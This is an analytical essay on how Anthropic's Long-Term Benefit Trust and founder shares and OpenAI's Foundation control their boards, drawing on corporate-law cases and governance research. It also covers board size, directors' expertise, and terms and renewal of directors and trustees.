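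Anthropic created the Class T stock when it closed a funding round in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the Trust's power over the board was to grow as time passed and the company raised more money. Pasricha's *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic* reports that early on the Trust controlled one of five seats and was due to control three. The board later grew to seven seats, which raised the number needed for a majority to four.

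The first Trust appointee was Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, who joined in 2024. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025 (Advanced Television, *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). Chris Liddell, a former White House official and former finance chief at Microsoft, came next. On 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board".

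That announcement puzzled Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, because it was unclear who the fourth Trust-appointed director was. It was almost certainly Liddell. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that Anthropic did not mention the Trust when it announced his appointment, but shows by elimination that he must hold one of the Trust's seats. Anthropic had promised the Trust a majority by September 2027, so the company was well ahead of schedule.

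Anthropic gave the Trust a right to a majority of the board seats, but the Trust has a majority of the votes only when it fills them. Its majority lasted about five weeks. All seven seats were full on 18 May, when Palazzolo listed the directors for The Information, but Kreps resigned on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders. His seat was still empty on 7 October, less than three weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

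When Anthropic filed, one of the Trust's five seats was also vacant. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees, so the Trust is self-perpetuating, like the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, Fortune (2026) reported that a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the Trust.

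The company's certificate of incorporation implies that the Trust is party to a voting agreement, and loops pointed out that this agreement was not public in early October and might also bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

### Does the Trust control three seats or four?

Accounts of the Trust's power differ. In October, loops counted four Trust seats out of seven. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* instead reports that the Trust directly fills three seats and other stockholders fill three. According to Head Topics, the Trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person.

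The prospectus supports the higher number, with an exception. It describes the Class T directors as "a majority of the authorized members of our board", and a majority of seven is at least four. But it says that the Trust can "generally" elect and remove them, which leaves room for a seat with a different rule. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the full document, says there is such a seat. He agreed that the Class T directors are a majority but called one of their seats "trickier".

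The best reading is therefore that four seats belong to the Trust's class, but the Trust has full discretion over only three of them. The four-seat account by loops describes the certificate in force before the listing, so the consent rule may have been new. The detail about the committee is less certain than the rest because it comes from a software-assisted rewrite of a news story, but it fits both the wording of the prospectus and thezvi's description.

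The table shows how this reading applies to the directors in place in October 2026. The shared seat is assumed to be the vacant one because the Trust has three sitting directors and three seats that it fills alone.

| Director | Who filled the seat before the listing | Who fills it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders | General vote, in which Founder LLC has 50.1% |
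| Daniela Amodei, president and board chair | Common stockholders | General vote |
| Yasmin Razavi, of the venture firm Spark Capital | Preferred stockholders | General vote |
| Reed Hastings | The Trust | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust | The Trust |
| Vacant (formerly Jay Kreps) | The Trust | The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent |

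The listing also let the founders decide who held Razavi's board seat. Until then, investors with preferred shares had the right to fill it.

Head Topics reported that the founders were expected to control the nominating committee. The Standard named one founder on it, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq-listed companies normally need independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company", a status that The Standard attributed to the Trust's power over the board. The Trust's power thus allows a founder to sit on the committee that can block the Trust's choice of a fourth director.

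### How a contested vote would work

Suppose a new model does badly in a safety test and a director proposes delaying its release by three months. The Trust's three directors vote for the delay, and the Amodeis and Razavi vote against it. (The real directors might divide quite differently, since the Amodeis founded the company over concerns about safety.)

If someone holds the seventh seat, that person has the deciding vote. The Trust would not gain a vote by replacing its own three directors, nor would the founders by replacing Razavi. The Trust would need the committee's consent to remove the seventh director, and the committee cannot install its own candidate because the Trust makes the nomination. The rule therefore favours a candidate acceptable to both sides and makes that director hard to remove.

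If the seat is empty, the vote ties three to three. Under the certificate that loops described in October, the chief executive breaks ties as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei would then decide, and in this example the release would go ahead. If the certificate that took effect at the listing dropped the tie-break, Delaware's default rule would apply and the motion would fail for lack of a majority. The tie would then stop the release only if the release needed the board's approval. An empty seat therefore helps management whenever it can act without that approval.

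A vote on dismissing the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would go differently. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss him itself and has to work through the directors it chooses. With all seven seats full and everyone voting, its three directors would need the seventh to join them. With that seat empty, they could get only a tie, which Amodei's conflict of interest would prevent him from breaking, and the motion would fail. If he recused himself because of that conflict, the Trust's directors would win three to two, so control of the company could depend on its recusal rules.

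If Anthropic's board dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, he would remain a director, and his successor would report to a board that included him and had his sister as chair. Directors of a Delaware stock company cannot expel one another. Stockholders elected Amodei, so only they can remove him from the board without a court's help, and the founders control the stockholders' vote. OpenAI's board could remove Sam Altman both as chief executive and as a director in 2023 because a nonprofit's directors can have the power to expel one another.

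The Trust could influence the company without replacing directors, since the three it can replace at any time know that it has this power. The company must also notify the trustees before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trustees might then raise an objection through their directors before a vote. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so an objection has force only if directors are willing to act on it.

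### Founder control at other developers

Founders or parent companies choose the directors at several of Anthropic's competitors. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and SpaceX's June 2026 listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares with ten votes each, so he can elect the entire board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a similar majority at Alphabet. Google DeepMind's leaders answer to Alphabet's board.

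None of these companies has a body like the Trust. Anthropic's founders control the election of three of seven directors and must act as a group, while Musk and Zuckerberg can each act alone. However, Musk's and Zuckerberg's votes come largely from shares they own, so they bear much of the financial loss when a decision damages the company. The Class F share lets Anthropic's founders keep control while owning very little.

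### Should founders have this much power?

The main argument for founder control is that pressure for quick returns would reach the board directly if ordinary investors elected the three remaining directors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it may make decisions that conflict with investors' short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, and founders who cannot lose a vote are freer to make such decisions. The company described the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have stayed together for more than five years since leaving OpenAI and have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity.

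Investors seem willing to accept such arrangements. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reported by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures probably overstate the benefit of founder control, because founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on keeping their votes. The figures also measure returns to investors and have little bearing on safety.

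The most obvious objection is that managers help to choose their own supervisors. Two of the seven founders run Anthropic and sit on its board, and the others have worked beside them for years. A board is supposed to notice when executives have lost their judgment, but directors who share their assumptions may not. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told reporters that Silicon Valley has echo chambers whose members truly believe their work benefits humanity. She suggested that someone inside one might not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit.

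The founders' pledge reduces their financial interest in Anthropic, but they would still have a large one. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported before the listing, each founder's shares would be worth roughly $21 billion, and giving away 80% would leave about $4 billion. The trustees have no stake in the company, so if having no financial interest is the reason to trust someone with power over it, there is more reason to trust the trustees than the founders.

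Founder control can also shut out investors who want more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Activist stockholders had tried for years to raise child-safety policies at its annual meetings, but management resisted. They could not win a vote that Zuckerberg opposed, because he held a majority of the votes. Their efforts are a counterexample to the assumption behind the usual argument for insulating a safety-minded board, which is that outside stockholders will care only about profit.

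At Anthropic, the Trust can check the founders even when stockholders cannot. This makes the 50.1% easier to defend than Zuckerberg's majority, but also makes the seventh seat more important. Investors have no say in choosing the Trust's fourth director, so the founders' veto over that choice protects the founders from the Trust. One could defend the veto as protection against trustees who turn out to be careless or hostile to the company, since nobody outside the Trust elects them. But investors already have a way to end the Trust, and thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expected the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the Trust taking over only after enough of them had left.

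## How many directors should there be, and with what skills?

OpenAI Group PBC appears to have nine directors, and Anthropic had six directors and one empty seat when it filed its prospectus. Each director has a vote, so adding a seat, removing one or leaving one empty can change the outcome of a board decision. A small board also has room for only a few kinds of expertise.

### Adding, removing and filling seats

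In Delaware, a company's bylaws set the number of directors unless its certificate of incorporation does. Many companies set a range and let the board choose a number within it. By default, the sitting directors can fill a new or vacant seat, even if they are too few for a quorum. If the seat belongs to one class of shares, the directors elected by that class fill it. Removing an occupied seat is harder. In *Crown EMAK Partners v. Kurz* (2010), Delaware's Supreme Court rejected a bylaw that would have cut a board below its number of sitting directors.

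Delaware's default quorum is a majority of all board seats, including empty ones. Suppose two members of a six-member board leave, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. If the board keeps six seats, the quorum is four, so any of the four remaining directors can prevent a vote by staying away. With all four present, a motion needs three votes. If the board reduces its size to four seats, the quorum falls to three, and two votes can pass a motion when three directors attend.

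In *Applied Energetics v. Farley* (2020), the only remaining director of a small company had issued himself 25 million shares. The Court of Chancery held that he could not act alone on a board with more than one seat. Delaware law would have let him appoint other directors first.

Anthropic's board has seven seats, one of them vacant. Unless its bylaws depart from the default, a quorum is four directors, so neither the Trust's three directors nor the other three can hold a valid meeting alone. Filling the vacancy with a fourth Trust appointee would give the Trust's directors a quorum of their own.

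The Trust was slow to fill board seats even before Jay Kreps's resignation left one empty. It planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Kreps until May 2024. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, ailabwatch questioned the delay.

Adding seats can change who holds a board majority even if no director leaves. At the end of 1987, the mining company Atlas had seven directors, and its certificate of incorporation allowed up to fifteen. Blasius Industries, which owned about 9% of the stock, proposed enlarging the board to fifteen and electing eight new directors, who would have outvoted the existing seven. Atlas's board quickly added two seats and filled them itself. Blasius could then fill at most six seats, too few to outvote the nine sitting directors. In *Blasius v. Atlas* (1988), the Court of Chancery struck down the two appointments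 because the board had made them mainly to stop stockholders from electing a new majority.

Anthropic's expansion of its board from five seats to seven would have weakened the Trust if the Trust's class had kept only the three seats first planned for it, because three is not a majority of seven. Anthropic now defines the class's share as a majority of the authorised seats, so the class would have at least five seats on a board of nine.

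The OpenAI Foundation became less dependent on the PBC's directors in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), joined its board. Axios's *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation announced that he would be only a non-voting observer at the PBC. If there have been no other changes, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom make up the PBC's board.

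Before September, four directors who were outvoted on the PBC's board could at best tie a vote on the Foundation's board, even with Zico Kolter's support. With Christiano's support as well, they would have six of eleven votes, enough to replace PBC directors if all six agreed. OpenAI had promised in *Our structure* that, within a year of the October 2025 restructuring, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that promise.

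### Evidence on board size

The best-known study is David Yermack's *Higher Market Valuation of Companies with a Small Board of Directors* (1996), which covered 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Yermack compared board size with Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Companies with larger boards had a lower Q, even after he adjusted for company size, industry and growth prospects. He estimated that a company lost as much value when its board grew from six to twelve directors as when it grew from twelve to twenty-four. Chief executives with small boards also faced a stronger threat of dismissal for poor performance. A common explanation is that directors on large boards leave the work to one another.

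In *Boards: Does One Size Fit All?*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008) argued that the best board size depends on the company. They used 8,165 annual observations of American companies from 1992 to 2001 and treated a company as more complex if it was larger, more diversified or deeper in debt. Tobin's Q, a measure of company value, rose with board size at complex companies, whose managers presumably need more advice, and fell with it at simple ones. The number of outside directors drove this result. They also found some evidence that companies that spend heavily on research do better with a higher proportion of insiders. OpenAI and Anthropic are both large and research-heavy, so the study gives them reasons to add outsiders and to keep executives on the board.

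Later work has not settled the matter. *The Impact of Board Size on Firm Performance* (Guest, 2009) covered 2,746 British listed companies and found that larger boards were associated with worse performance, most strongly at large companies, which is hard to reconcile with the American result. Cause and effect are also difficult to separate, because a company in trouble may add directors. *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance* (Wintoki, Linck and Netter, 2012) accounted for the influence of past performance on board structure and found, in data on about 6,000 companies, that board structure had no causal effect on current performance. The evidence therefore gives no good basis for recommending a particular number of directors, even to a company that cares only about profit.

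The results carry over poorly to a board with a safety mandate. If directors delay a profitable but dangerous model, Q will probably fall, so their decision would appear as a failure in a study of this kind. The finding about dismissal is more relevant, because a safety mandate also depends on directors who can act against a chief executive. However, the companies Yermack studied had about twelve directors on average, so his data are a weak guide to choosing between seven and eleven. The better argument against a very small board is that a few resignations can shift control of the company, as OpenAI's history shows.

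### Which skills the directors have

An AI researcher on a board can ask whether a safety test would have detected the danger it was meant to find. Someone with a national security background can better judge whether a foreign government could steal the model. Lawyers know what the board may do and how to document it. Experience of running a large organisation helps directors get managers to report bad news, or replace a chief executive without staff leaving.

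Financial skill matters too, because these companies have large obligations. thezvi put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's directors oversee a charity worth about $130 billion, which had not found an executive director by mid-2026, according to Inside Philanthropy.

Stock exchange rules favour finance over the other skills, and none requires a director who can read a safety evaluation. Nasdaq requires an audit committee of at least three independent directors who can read financial statements, although it gives newly listed companies a year to comply fully. Anthropic's exemptions as a controlled company do not cover this rule. On a board of seven with two executives, at least three of the other five directors must therefore be able to read financial statements.

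OpenAI has already recruited for this purpose. Robin Vince, the BNY chief executive who joined in July 2026, will chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. The OpenAI Foundation noted that he was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs.

The table sorts the directors by main background, though several could fit in more than one row.

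| Main background | OpenAI Foundation (11 directors) | Anthropic (6 directors) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | Dario Amodei |
| Technology companies | Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo | Daniela Amodei, Reed Hastings |
| Finance and investment | Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Yasmin Razavi, Chris Liddell |
| Medicine and health | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Vas Narasimhan |
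| Law | Nicole Seligman | None |
| National security | Paul Nakasone | None |

Four of these seventeen people have researched AI safety or led a team responsible for it. Kolter studies the safety and robustness of machine learning systems (OpenAI, 2024). Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Dario Amodei worked on the same technique, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires* reported that his sister Daniela was OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. Altman has overall responsibility for OpenAI's safety work, but counting him on that basis would mean counting almost any AI executive.

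None of the four is an outside director with a vote on the board of the company that builds the models. Kolter and Christiano are only observers on OpenAI Group PBC's board, and the Amodeis are Anthropic's two most senior executives. The gap is less serious at OpenAI, because Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and Christiano is a member. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, but its members, according to Reuters, are Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom has a background in AI safety.

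None of the four directors the Trust has chosen for Anthropic's board is a safety researcher. Three had led large companies and one was a former finance chief. This supports thezvi's complaint that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' own backgrounds may help explain their choices. The four in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus came from global health, national security, economics and physics, though Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, was a trustee in 2023.

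### Should more directors be AI researchers?

One argument for more technical directors is that boards depend on managers' reports, which directors may legally rely on, and a director without technical knowledge may not notice that a report leaves out an important test. OpenAI's directors had this problem in 2023, when they depended on Altman to tell them which safety reviews had taken place. Technical knowledge is also becoming harder to acquire on the job. When Christiano joined the Foundation's board, he said that capabilities had advanced very rapidly while alignment "remains a difficult technical problem".

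A board can hire experts, however, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on outside advisers whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. On this view, directors mainly need the judgment to weigh conflicting advice and enough standing for staff, investors and governments to accept their decisions. Anthropic made this kind of case for Narasimhan, quoting Daniela Amodei as saying that he had overseen more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry, and that getting powerful technology to people safely was Anthropic's daily concern too. Altman's firing in 2023 also supports this view, because the directors who fired him included OpenAI's chief scientist and an AI policy researcher but lacked preparation and the confidence of the staff.

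A board with no specialists may ask outside advisers the wrong questions or let managers choose the advisers. Experience in another industry may also not transfer well. Drug companies have to satisfy a regulator, using trials with agreed measures of success, whereas AI developers design many of their own tests. Narasimhan probably knows what a careful approval process looks like, but he would still need help judging whether Anthropic's tests are good.

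Directors with technical knowledge are not necessarily cautious. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and performed worse during it. The directors may have understood the profitable risks well enough to support them. An AI developer that filled its board with machine learning researchers could likewise take more risk and do worse for it, so experience in safety work is a better qualification than general technical skill.

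One such director with a vote would fix the most obvious gap at either company, and two would be better. Directors who cannot judge a lone specialist's claims have to accept or ignore them, but two specialists can test each other's reasoning in front of the board. Qualified candidates will be hard to find, because few people have the expertise and many of those who do have worked for the companies they would oversee. Christiano, for example, has worked for OpenAI and has been a trustee of the body that chooses most of Anthropic's directors.

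## How long should directors and trustees serve?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a limit on how long a director or trustee may serve. Short service is normal for Anthropic's trustees. Nine people have held the Trust's five seats since 2023, and five of them have left. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, had earlier been an Anthropic trustee for about seven months. Adam D'Angelo, by contrast, has been an OpenAI director since April 2018.

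### Terms on paper

| Body | Length of a term | Who decides whether someone stays | Term limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | One year | The trustees | None published |
| Anthropic's board, seats the Trust fills | Apparently one year for now | The Trust | None published |
| Anthropic's board, other seats | Apparently one year for now; three years if the board becomes classified | Stockholders, mainly the founders for now | None published |
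| OpenAI Foundation's board | Not published | The Foundation's directors | None published |
| OpenAI Group PBC's board | Not published | The Foundation | None published |

Neil "Buddy" Shah has chaired Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since the company announced the first trustees in 2023, so he should now be in his fourth one-year term.

The entries for Anthropic's directors are based on Delaware's default rule: stockholders elect the whole board every year unless the company has a classified board. Directors whose terms have ended stay in office until successors replace them. A company that skips an election therefore extends every director's service, although a stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order a meeting if 13 months pass without one.

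OpenAI adopted governance guidelines in March 2024 but appears not to have published them. If the PBC follows Delaware's default, the Foundation elects the PBC's directors each year. Because the two boards overlap so much, most of the Foundation directors voting would be renewing their own PBC seats.

California sets only a weak limit on how long directors of charities incorporated there can serve. Under the state's Corporations Code, a charity without voting members can give its directors terms of up to six years, and the term is one year if the charity's articles and bylaws don't set one. The code doesn't limit the number of terms, so a director could serve five in a row, for a total of thirty years. The rule generally doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is headquartered in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, because the state of incorporation governs how a corporation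 chooses its directors.

### Anthropic's future classified board

Anthropic plans to divide its directors into three groups with three-year terms, but only after the founders' Class F share is gone, which is probably a long way off. Five of the seven founders would first have to leave Founder LLC. A 90-day wait and then a 450-day transition would follow, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic would then redeem the share for no payment, about eighteen months after the fifth founder leaves.

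thezvi expects the share to last until well after Anthropic anticipates the singularity, meaning a period of runaway AI progress. If he is right, the founders' votes, and not staggered terms, will shape the board during the years when its decisions matter most.

Seven seats would split into groups of two, two and three, with one group elected each year. A challenger needs four seats for a majority, so it would have to win at two annual meetings. After their first defeat, the sitting directors would have a year to change course or find a friendlier investor.

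Such delays have been very effective against hostile bids. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) examined hostile bids for American companies from 1996 to 2000 and found no bidder that had won control in a board election when the target had a staggered board it could not circumvent. Targets with such boards stayed independent 61% of the time, compared with 34% for other targets. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) found no evidence that adopting a staggered board lowers a company's value, although investors often assume that this protection costs them money. Among companies engaged in innovation, value tended to rise.

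The example of seven seats assumes that the same voters fill all of them, but at Anthropic the public could fill only three, even after the founders' share has gone. The Trust would still fill the other four through its own class of shares. It is unclear whether these Class T seats will belong to the three groups. A KSL news report on the plan refers to the board as a whole, which suggests that they will. But company charters often leave directors elected by a special class of shares out of the groups, and Delaware law lets a certificate of incorporation give such directors their own terms.

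If the Class T seats stay outside the groups, each group would contain just one director. Public stockholders could replace one director a year, and after three years they would have only three of the seven seats.

If the Class T seats are part of the classified board, the Trust's power to remove directors becomes critical. Suppose two of the four seats are in the first group up for election and one is in each of the other two groups. By default, Delaware law allows stockholders to remove directors from a classified board only for cause. Without cause, the Trust could replace two of its directors at the first election, a third a year later and the fourth a year after that. This two-year delay would be useful if someone hostile to Anthropic's mission gained control of the Class T share, a possibility the company has planned for, but harmful if the trustees correctly judged that their own directors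 had stopped paying attention to danger.

Directors on a classified board can by default be removed only for cause, but a company's certificate of incorporation can override that rule. Anthropic's prospectus gives the Trust general authority to "elect and remove" its directors without mentioning cause. If the Trust keeps that authority once the board is classified, staggered terms will barely restrict the Trust or anyone who captures it.

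### Nine trustees in just over three years

The Trust has had far more turnover than its founding documents required. The table counts service from September 2023, when the first trustees were announced. For the four trustees serving in October 2026, it counts service to December. It dates arrivals and departures to the month.

| Trustee | Background | Arrived | Left | Months served | Reason for leaving |
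|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Global health | September 2023 | Still serving | 39 | |
| Kanika Bahl | Anti-poverty charity | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism charity | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 | End of term |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | September 2023 | April 2024 | 7 | Job at the US AI Safety Institute |
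| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | September 2023 | December 2023 | 3 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | Still serving | 18 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and public policy | January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 | Job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | July 2026 | Still serving | 5 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | October 2026 | Still serving | 2 | |

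Trustees have served for an average of 15 months and a median of seven. The five who have left averaged slightly under 15 months, so recent arrivals don't explain the low average.

When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, it said that Bahl and Robinson had concluded their terms. They had served for about two years and four months, which is not a whole number of one-year terms. The terms may have started on some other date, or the two may have stayed on until the Trust was ready to replace one of them.

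Vacancies have been a bigger problem than departures. Over 39 months, trustees filled only 137 of a possible 195 months of service across the Trust's five seats, so about 30% of seats were vacant on average. The Trust has not had five trustees since Matheny left in December 2023. Christiano's departure reduced it to three for 14 months, and it was back at three for much of 2026. NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* reported that Anthropic planned to add a fifth trustee after Bernanke. But Cuéllar left the following month to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Stubbs's arrival brought the number back only to four.

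Those gaps coincided with the Trust's most important decisions, its choices of directors. The Trust had three trustees when Anthropic announced each of the four directors it has chosen: Jay Kreps in May 2024, Reed Hastings in May 2025, Chris Liddell in February 2026 and Vas Narasimhan in April 2026. If the trustees decide by majority, two people could have decided each appointment. Shah is the only current trustee who was in office when the Trust chose Kreps and Hastings.

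Anthropic describes the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. A new trustee who knows little about Anthropic's models needs time to learn which questions to ask, and will have to learn much of this from the managers the Trust exists to check. Kreps had served for two years when he resigned, longer than six of the nine trustees have.

### How OpenAI's directors have left since 2024

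Two directors have left OpenAI's board since its reconstruction in March 2024, neither because a term ended. Fidji Simo, who joined that month, gave up her seat in 2025 when OpenAI hired her to run its applications business. Larry Summers, one of the three directors who took over after Sam Altman's firing, resigned in November 2025, a week after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He had served for two years.

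Outsiders can learn very little from these departures about how OpenAI decides which directors to keep. Simo had become an executive and Summers was withdrawing from public life, so the other directors did not have to judge in public whether either had done the job well. With fixed terms, they would at least have to consider that question on a known date.

If no one else has joined or left, the Foundation's ten outside directors had served an average of two and a half years by December 2026. Without D'Angelo, who had served eight years and eight months, the average was 22 months.

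### Do long-serving directors do a better job?

The usual argument for term limits is that directors grow attached to the managers they oversee. A director who has worked and socialized with a chief executive for ten years finds it harder to say that the latest safety report is inadequate. The director may also have approved the decisions that now need criticism. A new director has no such record to defend and may know more about current technology. D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board two months before the company released its first GPT model, and almost everything it now sells has been invented since then.

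Experience is also valuable because a director who remembers that managers promised a safety test two years ago can ask why it never took place. Long service may also give a director more standing with employees and investors, although it didn't at OpenAI in 2023. D'Angelo had been on the board for more than five years and Helen Toner for about two when they voted to fire Altman, and most of the staff still sided with him.

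The best-known study of the subject, *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018), supports both arguments. It compared the average tenure of outside directors at American companies with the companies' market value and accounting performance. Both measures rose with average tenure up to a point, then fell. The quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and decisions on chief executives' pay followed the same pattern. An earlier version by Huang alone put the peak at an average of about nine years.

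This pattern could have other causes. For example, a company in trouble may replace its directors, which would make short tenure look harmful. Huang and Hilary therefore looked at companies where an outside director had died suddenly, because nobody chose the timing of these deaths. Share prices tended to rise when the death moved the board's average tenure towards the apparent optimum and to fall when it moved the average away. This is better evidence than the simple comparison, though sudden deaths are rare and share prices reflect only what investors expect. *Board Tenure and Firm Performance* (Livnat, Smith and colleagues, 2021) also found that the benefits of longer tenure reversed after about nine years.

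By contrast, in *Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits?*, Dou, Sahgal and Zhang (2015) found that independent directors with very long service attended meetings more reliably and sat on more committees. Companies with more of these directors paid their chief executives less, were more likely to replace a chief executive who performed badly and were less likely to misreport earnings on purpose. This may be partly because boards keep their best directors and let weaker ones go. Even so, the findings cast doubt on the assumption that long service turns a director into the chief executive's friend. They also concern oversight, which matters more to a safety mandate than market value does.

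The *UK Corporate Governance Code* (2024), which the Financial Reporting Council publishes for companies listed in London, lists more than nine years on a board as a circumstance likely to impair a director's independence. The director can stay, and the board can still call them independent if it explains why. The code also recommends that every director stand for re-election annually and that the chair normally step down after nine years. Singapore's exchange is stricter and no longer lets listed companies count any director as independent after nine years. Neither Nasdaq nor the New York Stock Exchange has a comparable test.

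D'Angelo would pass nine years on the board in April 2027. Under the British code, the Foundation would then have to justify publicly why it still counted him as independent. It could make a reasonable case, since he voted to fire Altman and later served beside him. No other outside director at OpenAI would reach that point before late 2032. At Anthropic, none of the Trust's three current directors had served two years by December 2026.

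A nine-year limit would therefore change almost nothing at either company today. In 2024, the average independent director of an S&P 500 company had served for just under eight years, according to the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart. OpenAI's outside directors and Anthropic's trustees have served for far less time, and on Huang and Hilary's curve, another year of service at that stage still makes a board better. Both companies more urgently need to keep good people long enough for them to become useful.

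Term limits can still be useful. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune that governance arrangements have to work for the long term, so people designing them have to imagine successors "who are not as congenial" as the people now in charge. Directors find it easier to agree to a limit when it won't affect any of them for years. If a limit is introduced later, whoever sets it can choose a length that removes a particular critic. The term limits that the owner of Ben & Jerry's imposed on the ice cream company's independent board forced out its chair.

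Term limits can also shift power in unintended ways. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) drew on a 2002 survey of legislators in all fifty American states, many of which had recently adopted limits. It reported that the limits had strengthened governors and the bureaucracy and weakened party leaders and committee chairs. Company boards are much smaller and meet less often, but limits seem likely to affect them in a similar way. Managers work at the company full time and control most of the information, so they gain power when the directors supervising them are regularly replaced.

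### Who decides on renewal

How strictly a one-year term holds a director or trustee accountable, and to whom, depends on who can renew it. Nobody outside the trust elects Anthropic's trustees, so each depends on the others for renewal.

Suppose one of the four trustees wants to replace an Anthropic director who keeps approving risky releases, and the other three would rather avoid a confrontation. If renewing a trustee's term requires a majority of her colleagues, two of the three can end her service within a year by not voting to renew it. They need not accuse her of misconduct or give a reason, and the public may learn only that her term ended. A trustee who foresees this may raise her concern more gently or drop it.

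The company may also have some influence. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that the existing trustees select new members in consultation with Anthropic. This is sensible, since the company may know of a conflict that the trustees have missed. But consulting the company before renewing a trustee's term would let managers comment on the people supervising them. Anthropic has not said whether this happens.

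There is no evidence that the Trust has withheld renewal to punish anyone. Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar left for reasons connected with their other work, and nothing suggests that Bahl and Robinson wanted to stay. But the threat of non-renewal could influence a trustee without leading to a departure.

International courts have dealt with the same problem. Members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which ruled on trade disputes, served four-year terms that could be renewed once. In 2016 the United States blocked the renewal of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, because it objected to decisions he had taken part in. The European Court of Human Rights replaced its judges' renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms in 2010 to protect their independence.

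Bernanke served under a similar arrangement at the Federal Reserve. Its governors have 14-year terms, staggered so that one ends every two years, and a governor who completes a full term can't be reappointed. The chairman, however, serves in that post for four years at a time, and the president and the Senate must approve each renewal. Bernanke won a second term as chairman, then left in 2014 with six years remaining on his term as a governor.

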